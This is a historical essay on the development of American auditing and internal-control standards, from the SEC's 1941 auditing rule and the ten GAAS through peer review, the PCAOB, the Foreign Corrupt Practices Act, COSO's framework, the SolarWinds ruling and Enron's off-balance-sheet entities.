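Later statements applied the rules to particular cases. In February 1940 the Institute's committee decided that a department store's auditor did not need a reply from every customer. The auditor could tell a sample of customers what balance the store's books showed and ask them to write back if it was wrong. In another case, a company wanted its auditors to stay at head office and rely on its own staff's reports about its branches, which held over 90 per cent of its receivables and about 60 per cent of its inventory. The committee advised the auditors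 to give no opinion at all on those terms.

This was much faster than the work on accounting principles. One likely reason is that the new procedures made audits more expensive but did not change an honest company's profit, so managers had less reason to fight than they later did over the investment credit. Auditors also expected the SEC to act if they did not. The SEC praised the changes and decided not to prescribe audit steps itself "until experience should prove the contrary".

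The statement committed auditors to little on fraud, however. It said an ordinary audit was not designed to discover every theft, because that would require examining every transaction, which would be prohibitively expensive. The SEC accepted that an audit might miss minor thefts, but considered finding gross overstatements one of an audit's major purposes. The profession took almost fifty years to clearly accept this view in a standard.

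Auditors also asked managers for written statements. In 1941 a subcommittee of the Institute surveyed 52 firms and found that many had company officials sign statements about inventory and debts. These reminded managers that they were responsible for the accounts, but did not reduce the auditor's work. Some firms got separate signatures from the people who knew the quantities, prices and condition of the goods. The subcommittee noted that a senior executive who signed for everything might only be confirming that he had given instructions and assumed his subordinates were following them. Sarbanes-Oxley later addressed this weakness by making executives certify the channels through which subordinates report to them.

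### A duty to follow standards that nobody had written

The SEC's next step was a rule of February 1941 that required the auditor's report on accounts filed with the SEC to state whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards applicable in the circumstances". The report also had to name any normal procedure that the auditor had omitted for a significant item, and give the reason.

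No document set out those standards. On 14 February the Institute's committee on auditing procedure complained that an auditor could not state as a fact that his work met a standard that was "undefined and indefinable", and asked the SEC to let auditors begin the sentence with "In our opinion". The SEC's chief accountant refused a week later. Auditors could give an opinion on the company's accounts, but had to state as a fact that their own work met the standards, because anyone who practised as an expert already implied that it did.

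The order of events was as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1941 | The SEC adopts its rule, which takes effect on 1 March |
| October 1947 | The Institute's committee publishes a tentative statement with nine standards |
| September 1948 | The Institute's members adopt the nine |
| November 1949 | Members approve a requirement to give an opinion or disclaim one, which later becomes the tenth standard |
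| 1954 | The Institute publishes a 54-page booklet on the standards and their meaning |

So from March 1941 to September 1948 auditors declared that they had met standards their profession had not yet formally adopted. (Illinois used the same phrase in 2026 for audits of AI developers.) But the phrase had some meaning in 1941. The SEC explained in the release that "normal" procedures were those that skilled accountants ordinarily used and those that authoritative bodies had prescribed. To meet the standards, auditors also had to have properly trained people apply these procedures competently. They already had the Institute's 1936 bulletin on examining financial statements and the 1939 rules on inventory and receivables.

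The McKesson hearings had also shown how a regulator could judge an audit without a written general standard. The SEC asked twelve experienced practitioners what they would have done and compared their answers with what Price Waterhouse did. This method works only if practitioners do roughly the same work and can recognise a poor example of it. It is also expensive, and auditors can learn little from it in advance about what is expected of them, particularly where the experts disagree. Some of the twelve believed that an auditor should see the inventory, while others thought that checking the records was enough.

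In March 1941 the committee began to define the phrase more exactly. It distinguished procedures, which are the steps an auditor takes, from standards, which determine how much evidence those steps must produce. For example, a standard might require reasonable evidence that a company had priced its inventory by an accepted method. An auditor could meet it by checking purchase invoices, published prices or later sales. On this reading, the new sentence in the report meant that other competent auditors would have considered the work adequate in the same circumstances.

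The distinction between standards and procedures allowed the profession to write standards that applied to both banks and steelworks. The AICPA's *Statements on Auditing Standards* (2001) still made this distinction, describing standards as measures of an audit's quality and procedures as the acts an auditor performs.

### The ten standards

Under the 1948 resolution, the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in an auditor's report would refer to the adopted list. After a later addition, the list contained ten standards in three groups.

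| Group | What the standards require |
|---|---|
| General | 1. The auditor has adequate technical training and proficiency. |
| | 2. The auditor keeps an independent mental attitude. |
| | 3. The auditor takes due professional care in the audit and the report. |
| Field work | 4. The auditor plans the work adequately and supervises any assistants. |
| | 5. The auditor studies and evaluates internal control, to decide how far to rely on it and how much to test. |
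| | 6. The auditor obtains enough sound evidence, by inspection, observation, inquiry and confirmation, to support an opinion. |
| Reporting | 7. The report states whether the accounts follow generally accepted accounting principles. |
| | 8. The report states whether the company applied those principles consistently from one year to the next. |
| | 9. Readers may treat the disclosures in the accounts as adequate unless the report says otherwise. |
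| | 10. The report gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, or states that the auditor cannot give one and why. |

Under the general standards, a court or regulator could check whether an auditor had a licence and relevant experience, and whether anyone had reviewed his work. It could not observe whether he had an independent "mental attitude", so the SEC looked at his relationships instead. In one case, it ruled that an accountant was not independent because he, a partner and their wives held shares in the client. Over four years, the shares had made up between 1½ and 9 per cent of their combined wealth. The SEC did not need to prove that the shares had affected the audit, because bias could be unconscious and impossible to prove.

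In March 1941, the SEC's chief accountant similarly decided that an auditor could not count as independent because the company he audited had promised to cover his losses from any lawsuit over the audit, unless he had acted wilfully. Without the risk of paying for his own negligence, the auditor would lose "one of the major stimuli" to unbiased work.

The field work standards let an outsider examine the audit itself by checking the auditor's working papers for a plan, an assessment of the company's controls and evidence for each important figure. GAO's *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1970), a training guide from the congressional audit agency, includes the presumptions that evidence from independent outsiders is more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and that what an auditor sees in person is more persuasive than what someone tells him. By these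 measures, much of the evidence in the McKesson files was weak. Most of the weak evidence came from the company, and the rest came from outsiders whom the auditors had not investigated independently.

The supervision standard also covered a fault the SEC had found in 1940. Most companies closed their books on 31 December, so audit firms hired large numbers of temporary staff for a few months each year. Price Waterhouse did this more than comparable firms and had more staff per partner. The SEC concluded that the firm's partners could not have trained and supervised them adequately.

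A court or regulator could check whether an auditor had met the reporting standards by reading the auditor's report alongside the accounts. For example, if a company changed its method of depreciation and this materially affected the comparison with the previous year, the auditor had to mention the change in the report. If the company only revised its estimate of how long a machine would last, a note in the accounts was enough. The reporting standards also made GAAS depend on GAAP, because an auditor could not apply the seventh standard without accounting principles to compare the accounts with. In 1948 the Committee on Accounting Procedure was still writing those principles.

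The standards left many decisions to judgement. They used words such as "adequate", "due" and "sufficient" without specifying, for example, how many customers an auditor had to write to. A court would still need expert witnesses to apply the standards, but those experts now had to address the same ten points, which auditors knew in advance.

The standards protected auditors too. According to the GAO's summary of the Institute's later codification, an auditor was responsible for missing a fraud only if the failure clearly resulted from not following GAAS. The Institute had written GAAS, so it had considerable influence over when its own members were at fault.

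### Licences, examinations and ethics codes

Enforcement of auditing standards began with the states, which license accountants in America. New York passed the first licensing law in 1896. Other states followed, but Sriram and Vollmers note that some required an exam and substantial education and experience, while others required almost nothing.

In the mid-1910s the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission proposed that a federal bureau check the credentials of auditors whose reports went to the Federal Reserve Board. The profession formed the American Institute of Accountants in 1916, partly to show that it could control quality on its own. The Institute had an entrance examination, rules of conduct and an ethics committee that could discipline members. The chairman dropped his plan after the Institute also supplied the guidance that the Federal Reserve published as *Uniform Accounting*.

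The Institute offered its examination to the states as well. Only three state boards accepted in 1917, but most used it by 1937 and all of them by 1952, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting and Auditing in the 1930s*. Certificates from different states then reflected much the same examination standard. The states were slower to agree on education. New York was the first to require a college degree, in 1929, and nineteen jurisdictions still had no such requirement in 1968.

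The ethics code initially reached few accountants. There were about 15,000 certified public accountants in 1933, and the Institute and its main rival had about 2,000 members each. The two merged in 1936. *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still* (Doron, 2011) describes the pre-merger Institute as a club for the large Wall Street firms that looked down on the state certificate and on most of the people who held it. In 1933, the accountant Arthur Carter answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked him who audited the auditors.

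By the 1960s the Institute's rules required its members to follow the auditing standards. The Institute could expel an auditor who broke them, but only a state board could take away his licence. The SEC could bar an accountant from practising before it, which in effect ended his work for public companies. Investors could sue the auditor. These actions normally followed a complaint or a company's failure. Nobody regularly reviewed audits that appeared to have gone well, even though Coster's business had appeared to be doing well for over a decade.

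The profession also left the choice of auditor largely to managers. Coster and his comptroller had appointed Price Waterhouse by letter each year, and most directors never saw the detailed report. In 1940 the SEC recommended that shareholders elect the auditor, nominated by a committee of directors who were not company officers. Congress did not put the audit committees of listed companies in charge of hiring auditors until Sarbanes-Oxley.

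### Peer review and the Public Oversight Board

In the 1970s a series of corporate collapses and bribery scandals led Congress to ask why auditors had not given more warning. The Senate staff study *The Accounting Establishment* attacked the FASB and proposed that the government write auditing standards and inspect auditors' work. In November 1977 the Senate subcommittee remarked that, before its own inquiry, Congress had not studied the audit system thoroughly since creating it over forty years earlier (quoted in a 1978 research study for the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities). The AICPA replied to the staff study in its *Memorandum of Comment by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants*, which discusses how the profession set standards and protected auditors' independence.

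The Institute, by then called the AICPA, set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities in 1974 under Manuel Cohen, a former SEC chairman. The commission published its *Report of Tentative Conclusions* in 1977 and its final report in 1978. It found a gap between what the public expected from auditors and what auditors delivered, and thought it was mostly the auditors who needed to change. It wanted them to accept a duty to search for fraud and to detect any that normal professional skill and care would uncover.

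In September 1977 the AICPA created a section for firms that audited public companies. Each member firm had to undergo a peer review every three years. Reviewers, usually from another audit firm, examined its quality controls, read a sample of its audit files and published a report. A five-member Public Oversight Board, most of them from outside the profession, oversaw the programme. In 1978 Representative John Moss proposed a statutory body that would register and discipline auditors of public companies, but his bill failed.

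Peer review was an advance because reviewers now looked at audits that had not yet led to a scandal. Firms also had to write down their quality controls so that reviewers could test them. However, membership was voluntary at first, and the AICPA did not require it of its members who audited SEC registrants until 1990. The large firms reviewed one another, and the reviews did not lead to fines. A separate committee looked into alleged audit failures to decide whether the firm should change its controls, but it did not punish the people responsible. The AICPA normally postponed its own ethics cases while lawsuits were in progress.

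The Public Oversight Board could not discipline anyone either, and the firms' dues funded it. In 2000, it planned special reviews of whether firms were following the independence rules, but the AICPA's section told it that the firms would not pay for them.

Meanwhile, auditors accepted more responsibility for detecting fraud. The Institute's codification of the 1960s still said that people could not rely on an ordinary audit to disclose theft and similar irregularities. A 1977 standard told auditors to plan a search for material errors and irregularities, within the limits of an audit. In 1988 the AICPA issued nine new standards to narrow the gap that Cohen's commission had described. One required auditors to design the audit to give reasonable assurance of detecting material misstatements, including deliberate ones. Auditors also had to work with professional scepticism, assuming neither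 that managers were dishonest nor that they were unquestionably honest. This was close to what the SEC had asked for in 1940. A 1997 standard finally used the word "fraud" in its title.

Sriram and Vollmers compare two explanations for why a profession adopts examinations and ethics codes. It may want to protect the public, or it may want to protect its own status and income. They point out that both motives can lead to the same actions, so the existence of a code proves neither. The history of peer review is similarly ambiguous. Peer review began when Congress was threatening to take over, and it improved many firms' procedures. It was weakest at disciplining large firms, where the interests of the public and the profession differed most.

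In late 2001 Deloitte & Touche peer-reviewed Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report. Andersen's client Enron had just gone bankrupt, and Andersen's staff had shredded documents from the audit. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new private regulator without consulting the Public Oversight Board. The board's members promptly voted to dissolve the board.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

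Sarbanes-Oxley replaced this system for public companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. Only two members may be certified public accountants. Public companies and brokers must pay a fee to fund it, so auditors cannot stop an inquiry by withholding money. A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit an American public company, and the PCAOB can fine it or cancel its registration.

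The PCAOB could also write auditing standards, which the profession had done since 1939. In April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's existing standards on an interim basis, then gradually replaced them, beginning with those that the new law made urgent, such as the standard for auditing internal control. The general standards of 1948 on training, independence and care remained in its rulebook almost word for word until a new standard, adopted in 2024, replaced them.

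The larger change was inspection by the PCAOB's own staff. Every year they inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they inspect other firms with public clients at least every three years. They choose particular audits, often the riskier ones, read the working papers and question the audit team. The published report describes audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. Criticism of the firm's quality controls stays confidential if the firm corrects the problem within twelve months.

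In 2023 inspectors judged that 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed lacked sufficient evidence for the opinion, and in 2024 the figure was 39 per cent. For the four largest American firms it fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These percentages do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors seek out audits that are likely to have problems. A deficiency means that the auditor signed without doing enough work to know whether the client's accounts were right, not that the accounts were wrong. Under peer review the public rarely learned about such deficiencies at a large firm before its clients got into financial difficulty.

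Audit firms can cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files beforehand. But the firm cheated because a bad inspection report mattered to it. Congress added to the pressure with a 2020 law that requires the SEC to ban trading in a foreign company's securities if the PCAOB cannot inspect the company's auditor for a set number of years. In 2022 China gave the PCAOB's inspectors full access in the mainland and Hong Kong for the first time.

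The PCAOB's independence from the government is limited. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove PCAOB members at will, and the SEC has changed the board's leadership several times since. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and Congress left it out. The PCAOB entered 2026 still a separate body, but with a smaller budget and a new chair, former Ernst & Young partner Demetrios Logothetis.

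The PCAOB has also tried to extend certification to auditors. A standard it adopted in 2024 would require an audit firm's leaders to evaluate the firm's quality controls every year and certify the result to the PCAOB. In August 2025, the PCAOB postponed the standard's December 2025 effective date by a year because some firms were struggling to implement it.

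## How did internal control get a framework?

Auditors evaluated a client's internal control to plan their own tests, and people outside the company rarely heard the result. In 1977 Congress made internal control a legal duty for companies, using wording borrowed from auditors. Managers had no published framework for judging whether they met that duty until 1992.

### The auditors' definition

In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants described internal control as the measures a company takes to protect its cash and other assets and to check its bookkeeping for clerical errors. The Institute's special report *Internal control* (1949) widened the definition to include methods of making operations efficient and getting staff to follow managers' policies. Hay's *Internal control* (1993), a history of the concept in four countries, links the new interest in internal control to the growth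 of companies and a wartime shortage of audit staff, both of which made auditors rely more on their clients' controls.

Some auditors soon worried that they had promised too much. If internal control included efficiency, an auditor who had to evaluate it might be blamed for missing waste in a factory. Critics warned in 1957 that the definition could increase auditors' legal liability. The next year the profession divided internal control into accounting controls, which bear directly on the reliability of financial records, and administrative controls, which cover the rest. A rule that two people must sign large cheques is an accounting control, while a training course for sales staff is an administrative one. Auditors would be concerned mainly with accounting controls. A survey of audit firms suggests that they had never applied the wider definition.

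Auditors drew this line to limit their own work. Congress later adopted the narrower term, "internal accounting controls", for a different purpose.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977

In 1973, the Watergate special prosecutor's investigation led the SEC to companies that had made illegal political donations. The SEC then found that many companies had also bribed foreign officials, and in 1975 it invited others to come forward. More than 450 admitted questionable or illegal payments, totalling over $300 million according to GAO's *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981).

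The SEC was most disturbed by how companies had hidden the money. Staff had falsified the books, often with senior managers' knowledge, and some executives controlled secret funds they did not have to account for. *The Commission's Comments in Response to the GAO Draft Report* (Wade, 1981) explains that the SEC considered this serious even apart from the bribes, because published accounts always depend on the company's own records.

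In December 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. It banned bribes to foreign officials and gave companies that file with the SEC two further duties, whether or not they did business abroad. They had to keep books and records that "in reasonable detail" accurately and fairly reflected their transactions. They also had to maintain internal accounting controls that gave reasonable assurance of four things:

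1. Staff carry out transactions only as managers have authorised.
2. Staff record transactions so that the company can keep track of its assets and prepare accounts that follow GAAP.
3. Only people whom managers have authorised can get access to assets.
4. Someone compares the recorded assets with the actual assets at reasonable intervals and deals with any differences.

These four objectives came from the AICPA's auditing standards. According to *An Examination of the Accounting Provisions of the FCPA* (Feller, 1982), the drafters borrowed them so that accountants would recognise them. The accountants objected that other people would not understand language written for a specialised purpose.

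The objection was a good one, because the same words now had different consequences. An auditor who doubted a control could make up for it by testing more transactions, but a company with the same control might be breaking federal law. Anyone who wilfully violated these provisions faced a fine of up to $10,000 and up to five years in prison.

Congress apparently thought the objectives were specific enough. The conference report in the U.S. House of Representatives' *1977 Legislative History* (1977) explains that negotiators deleted the word "adequate" from the control duty because the bill already set out specific requirements. But the objectives describe what controls should achieve without setting a standard for how good they must be. If a wholesaler gives six people keys to its warehouse, the Act requires managers to authorise their access but gives no way to decide whether six is too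 many.

Companies also didn't know whether small errors violated the Act. Feller, a lawyer who co-chaired an American Bar Association committee on revising it, recalled SEC staff suggesting that an employee who claimed $20 for a taxi after driving to the airport had broken the law. Another of the association's committees argued that only material errors mattered. The SEC disagreed because many of the bribes had been far too small to be material to a large company's accounts.

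### The SEC asks managers to report

On 30 April 1979 the SEC proposed that managers include a statement on internal accounting control in each annual report, and that an independent auditor examine it. *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities* (Akers, 1991) describes two main objections. The statement would follow the 1977 Act so closely that a manager who reported a weakness might in effect be confessing to a violation, and the auditor's examination would be expensive. In the SEC Historical Society's *COSO at 30 Years* (2015), Richard Steinberg, who later led the writing of the COSO framework, recalls a third objection, that no accepted standard defined effective control.

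The SEC's staff recommended withdrawing the proposal in May 1980, and its chairman, Harold Williams, agreed. In his *Opening Statement* (1980) he gave a different reason, that companies and accountants were making good progress voluntarily. The SEC would revisit the question in three years. Williams conceded that giving the 1977 duties "meaningful content" would be difficult.

The GAO surveyed 250 of the thousand largest industrial companies about the Act. More than half of those that replied said "reasonable assurance" was not clear enough, and about 55 per cent thought complying with the accounting duties had cost more than it was worth. But almost all had reviewed their controls because of the Act, and over three-quarters of these had made changes. Companies hired so many internal auditors that the *Wall Street Journal* called the Act the "Internal Auditor Full Employment Act of 1977".

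The SEC took the survey as evidence that the law was working and that complaints about its ambiguity were exaggerated. The GAO thought fear of prosecution was making companies overspend. It recommended that Congress repeal the criminal penalties for breaking the accounting provisions and consider new ones for knowingly and wilfully falsifying records. Both positions are consistent with the survey. A vague duty made companies act, but they could not tell when they had done enough, and the survey did not measure whether the new controls were better.

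In January 1981, after seeing a draft of the GAO's report, the SEC tried to reassure companies. In *The Accounting Provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, Williams (1981) said the Act had caused anxieties "without equal" in his experience. The SEC would defer to managers' reasonable decisions and would not take action over inadvertent mistakes in the records. It would judge whether controls were reasonable, taking their cost into account: "Thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds." A jewel dealer would need stricter inventory controls than a cement dealer.

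Feller thought this statement could have prevented much of the uncertainty if the SEC had made it earlier. It showed companies how the SEC would use its discretion, but it still didn't list what a manager should examine before calling a system effective.

### World-Wide Coin

A court first applied the control duty at trial in 1983, in a case involving World-Wide Coin Investments, which sold rare coins and bullion in Atlanta. Joseph Hale, a former bank examiner and corporate auditor, took control of the company in July 1979, when it had over 40 employees and more than $2 million in assets. Two years later it had three employees and less than $500,000 in assets.

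*SEC v. World-Wide Coin Investments, Ltd* (1983), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, describes how the company operated under Hale. Employees had access to pre-signed cheques and could write them without approval. The company left its vault unguarded. One person recorded receipts and payments, banked the money, issued cheques and reconciled the bank statements, so nobody else would have noticed if she had stolen from the company. Its auditors warned Hale about these weaknesses in November 1979, and he did nothing. The company later could not adequately document more than $1.7 million of cheques made out to Hale, his other businesses or cash.

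Hale argued that the SEC had to prove intent and that proper controls would have bankrupted such a small company. The court rejected both arguments. It accepted that a company could weigh the costs of controls against their benefits, but the lack of controls had done much to ruin this company.

The court also admitted that the Act supplied "no specific standards by which to evaluate the sufficiency of controls", and that knowledgeable people could reach completely different conclusions. It inferred some basic requirements, such as supervising staff, separating record-keeping from custody of assets, and counting the inventory from time to time. World-Wide Coin would have failed almost any version of these requirements. The case showed that a court could identify a company with hardly any controls, but it gave companies with ordinary controls little help in judging whether theirs were sufficient.

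Other companies could not learn much from the courts either. Testifying for the SEC that July, Fedders (1983) reported that courts had still decided only one litigated case under the accounting provisions. The SEC had by then brought 29 civil cases under them, all of which also alleged disclosure violations, and most defendants had settled.

### The 1988 amendments

In 1981, the Senate passed a bill to revise the Act. Shad (1981), who had succeeded Williams as SEC chairman, told Congress that the bill would add a materiality threshold to both accounting duties. The bill did not become law. Congress amended the Act in August 1988 as part of a trade law, but did not add a materiality threshold.

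The amendments defined "reasonable detail" and "reasonable assurances" as the level that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". They also limited criminal liability under the accounting provisions to people who knowingly evade or fail to implement a system of internal accounting controls, or who knowingly falsify the company's records. The SEC could still bring civil cases without proving intent.

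Managers no longer risked prison for an honest misjudgement about controls. Sarbanes-Oxley later limited its criminal penalties in a similar way. The definition of reasonable assurance was less useful, because prudent officials can disagree about controls, such as how many people should have keys to a warehouse.

### The Treadway Commission

Several large financial firms failed in the early and mid-1980s, and Congress again held hearings. *The Treadway Commission Report*, a 1989 review by an SEC commissioner, lists the government bond dealers Drysdale and E.S.M. among the failures. In June 1985 five private organisations set up the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting under James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. The sponsors were the AICPA and associations representing accounting professors, finance executives, internal auditors and management accountants.

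Treadway's commission reported in October 1987 that it had found frauds in which senior managers controlled the transactions directly, outside the company's normal accounting controls. It wanted every public company's managers to report on internal control, but found that people disagreed about what the term meant. The AICPA and the internal auditors each had their own description, and academics had several more. The commission therefore asked its five sponsors to develop common guidance.

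In July 1988, before this guidance appeared, the SEC proposed that managers assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting were effective. The chief executive, the finance chief and the chief accounting officer would all sign the report. Akers analysed the letters of 115 respondents and found that most supported some kind of management report. About 40 per cent already published one. But among those who commented on the requirement to assess effectiveness, roughly 80 per cent opposed it, mainly because the SEC had given no definite criteria. They expected the reports to either repeat standard phrases or mislead investors, who would not know how each company had judged itself. The SEC never adopted the rule.

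Some of these respondents may just have wanted to avoid a new duty, and the lack of criteria was a respectable reason to give. But there was in fact a lack of criteria, and an official proposal for a signed report on controls had now failed twice.

### How COSO wrote its framework

The five sponsors became known as the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, or COSO. They hired the audit firm Coopers & Lybrand to write the guidance. Steinberg's team started in August 1989 and expected to take about a year, but did not finish until September 1992. More than a thousand people contributed through interviews, questionnaires, workshops and trials. An advisory council with executives from companies such as IBM and Shell Oil oversaw the work. COSO published a draft for comment in March 1991 and a revised draft in February 1992.

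COSO was a less independent standard-setter than the FASB. Its board members were volunteers, all five sponsors represented accounting or finance, and investors had no seat on the board. Coopers & Lybrand made what Steinberg calls a major financial investment in the project because it wanted to be seen as a leader in the profession. Its team decided what the text would say, subject to the board's final approval. But the public could object to two drafts before the framework became final, which was more than accountants had offered when they declared their first five principles accepted in 1933.

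The framework defines internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance about three kinds of objectives: effective and efficient operations, reliable financial reporting, and compliance with laws. This restored much of the breadth of the 1949 definition. Steinberg says his team knew why the SEC's proposals had failed and also wanted managers to have something to report against if Congress or the SEC tried again.

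Congress had acted before the framework was ready. In December 1991, after hundreds of savings banks had collapsed, it passed the FDIC Improvement Act. The chief executive and the chief financial or accounting officer of each large bank had to sign an annual assessment of its internal control over financial reporting, and an independent auditor had to attest to that assessment. Starting in 1993, regulators applied these requirements to banks with at least $500 million of assets. Winters and Guy (1992), in *Internal Control*, report that the regulators had indicated they would judge both the assessment and the auditor's attestation against COSO, which was still a draft. The banks got the final text about three months before the start of the first financial year the requirements covered.

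Steinberg suggests that Congress might have left section 404 out of Sarbanes-Oxley if COSO's framework had not existed. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the failures of 1980 and 1988 support it. The banking law is evidence against his claim, because Congress imposed the duty before the framework was finished. The risk was fairly low, since a second draft was nearly complete and the regulators had time to wait for the final version.

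### One payment and five components

COSO divides internal control into five components. Suppose a manufacturer receives a $40,000 invoice for machine parts and requires someone to approve it before payment. The table shows what a reviewer would look for under each component.

| Component | What it involves for the $40,000 payment |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Senior managers follow the payment rules themselves, and give the job of approval to a competent person who does not answer to the buyer. |
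| Risk assessment | Managers work out how payments could go wrong. Someone might invent a supplier, or a real supplier might send the same invoice twice or bill for parts it never delivered. |
| Control activities | The approver compares the invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record, and checks that the company has not already paid it. |
| Information and communication | The order and delivery record reach the approver in time, and the approver knows whom to tell if they do not match the invoice. |
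| Monitoring | Internal auditors regularly recheck a sample of payments, and managers correct any faults they find. |

Auditors were most familiar with control activities. Larry Rittenberg, a former chairman of COSO, recalls that before 1992 people tended to look at individual transactions and at whether different employees handled different steps. The AICPA had added the control environment to its auditing standard in 1988, but COSO set out all five components as criteria that managers as well as auditors could use.

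The wider view matters when someone powerful wants to get around a control. Suppose the finance chief wants the $40,000 paid today, although the warehouse has no record of a delivery, and he fired the last approver who refused him. The new approver signs. A reviewer who looks only for a signature will conclude that the control worked. The fault is in the control environment, and it may affect every other payment the finance chief cares about. The fraud at McKesson & Robbins also came from someone powerful, the company's president.

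### Protecting assets

The 1949 definition and the 1977 Act both included protecting a company's assets, but COSO treated this mainly as part of running operations well. A report limited to financial reporting could therefore leave out much of this protection. The GAO objected, and COSO had to decide in its 1994 addendum which asset losses such a report should cover.

COSO's definition covered losses from unauthorised acquisition, use or disposal of assets that could materially affect the accounts. This may include company money that an employee sends to an invented supplier, but not the loss when an authorised manager buys a machine that turns out to be useless, because accounting controls are not supposed to prevent bad business decisions. The SEC used nearly the same wording when it defined internal control over financial reporting in 2003.

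### Was it too general?

Winters and Guy, who both worked for the AICPA, described the case against the framework shortly before it was published. Critics thought that some of its criteria were too subjective to measure consistently, especially integrity, ethical values and the competence of managers. For example, two reviewers of the $40,000 payment can check whether the delivery record is in the file, but they may well disagree about whether the finance chief has enough integrity.

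COSO also used the idea of a material weakness to separate effective systems from ineffective ones. Auditors had developed this idea only for financial reporting, and no equivalent existed for operations or compliance. But regulators were asking auditors to give opinions on whether an organisation's controls would ensure a drug-free workplace or prevent discrimination in housing. Winters and Guy thought the profession knew very little about how to apply COSO's criteria to such questions.

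They also pointed out why good controls can matter more outside financial reporting. A company can correct an error that an auditor finds in its draft accounts before publishing them, but an audit in December cannot undo the harm if a landlord has spent the year illegally turning away tenants. Reports on controls could give earlier warning in these areas, but auditors had the least experience there. An audit likewise cannot undo the harm from a dangerous product that a company has already released.

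Even in financial reporting, auditors rarely reported a material weakness. Winters and Guy attributed this to a belief that any material weakness violated the 1977 Act. Auditors and managers therefore avoided the label, which kept useful information about controls hidden. In 1988 the AICPA created a lesser category, the "reportable condition", partly so that auditors could describe a defect without appearing to accuse the client of breaking the law. This is some of the best evidence in the history of internal control that legal liability can make reports less informative when what counts as a violation is a matter of judgement.

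Winters and Guy answered the charge of subjectivity by saying that COSO's criteria might be where GAAP had been forty years earlier, and that people would refine them. The comparison is fair, but it supports much of the charge, because in the early 1950s the Committee on Accounting Procedure still allowed companies to choose between methods that gave very different profits. By then, though, executives had been signing financial statements under threat of lawsuits for almost twenty years.

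Rittenberg says COSO had less influence in the 1990s than its creators had hoped, although textbooks taught it to new auditors. The AICPA's *Amendments to Statements on Auditing Standards* (1995) proposed aligning auditors' definition of internal control with COSO's, so that auditors and managers would use the same terms.

After small companies asked for a simpler version, COSO worked out the principles implied by the 1992 text, and in 2013 it made them an explicit part of the framework. The 2013 framework has 17 principles, and a company cannot call its system effective unless every relevant one is present and working. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2014), which adapts the framework for public agencies, also has 17: five for the control environment, four for risk assessment, three for control activities, three for information and communication, and two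 for monitoring.

The principle on integrity shows how much this helped. Under COSO's more detailed guidance, reviewers consider whether the company has written down its standards of conduct, communicated them to staff, checked whether people follow them, and dealt with those who don't. Two reviewers could agree on all four points but might still disagree about the finance chief's integrity, even if he had signed the code of conduct.

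### Does accounting control include cybersecurity?

Russian hackers inserted malicious code into software updates from SolarWinds, a company whose products help organisations manage their computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, installed the updates in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, accusing them of misleading investors. It also claimed that the company's weak cybersecurity violated the control duty in the 1977 Act.

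The SEC relied on the Act's third objective, that only authorised people can access assets. It argued that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were among the company's most important assets, and that poor passwords and access rules had left them exposed. While that case was pending, the SEC used a similar theory against the printing company R.R. Donnelley, which paid about $2.1 million to settle in June 2024.

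In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the SEC's control claim against SolarWinds. He held that "internal accounting controls" meant controls over a company's financial accounting. The surrounding words in the Act concern transactions, financial statements and comparing recorded assets with actual ones, and Congress had taken them from auditing literature on the same subjects. He accepted that cybersecurity was vitally important, but reasoned that the SEC's reading would also let it regulate how companies chose padlocks for their storage sheds or vetted their night guards.

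The judge let the SEC continue with fraud claims about a security statement on the company's website. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case, so no appeals court has reviewed the decision. The decision does not bind other district judges, but it is the most detailed ruling on whether the 1977 duty covers cybersecurity. Under its reasoning, accounting controls would generally also exclude an AI company's protections against theft of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), even if the weights were its most valuable asset.

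## How ready were the standards when certification began?

Executives signed the first Sarbanes-Oxley certifications in August 2002. By then accounting and auditing standards were long and detailed, and COSO's control framework was ten years old. But outside banking, hardly anyone had examined a company's controls to publish a conclusion about whether they worked. Auditors of public companies got a detailed standard for doing this in 2004, and managers got guidance in 2007. Enron had just misled its investors by designing transactions to get around the accounting rules, which were the most mature part of the system.

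### Enron and the 3 per cent test

Enron borrowed heavily through separate legal entities that it had set up. Under accounting guidance from the early 1990s, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put at risk an investment equal to at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets.

Suppose an entity buys $100 million of power plants with $97 million of loans and $3 million from an outside investor. If the entity passes the test, the company that arranged the deal shows none of the loans on its balance sheet, but if the investor puts in only $2.9 million, the company must show all of them. Auditors could easily check the investor's share, and Enron's finance staff could design entities that only just passed.

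Enron created an entity called Chewco in 1997 and wrongly left it out of its accounts. To be left out, Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside money at risk, but the bank that supplied nearly all of it had demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, so more than half was never at risk. In November 2001 Enron admitted the error and added Chewco and a related partnership to its accounts, which cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $405 million and raised its debt at the end of 2000 by $628 million. Enron filed for bankruptcy the next month.

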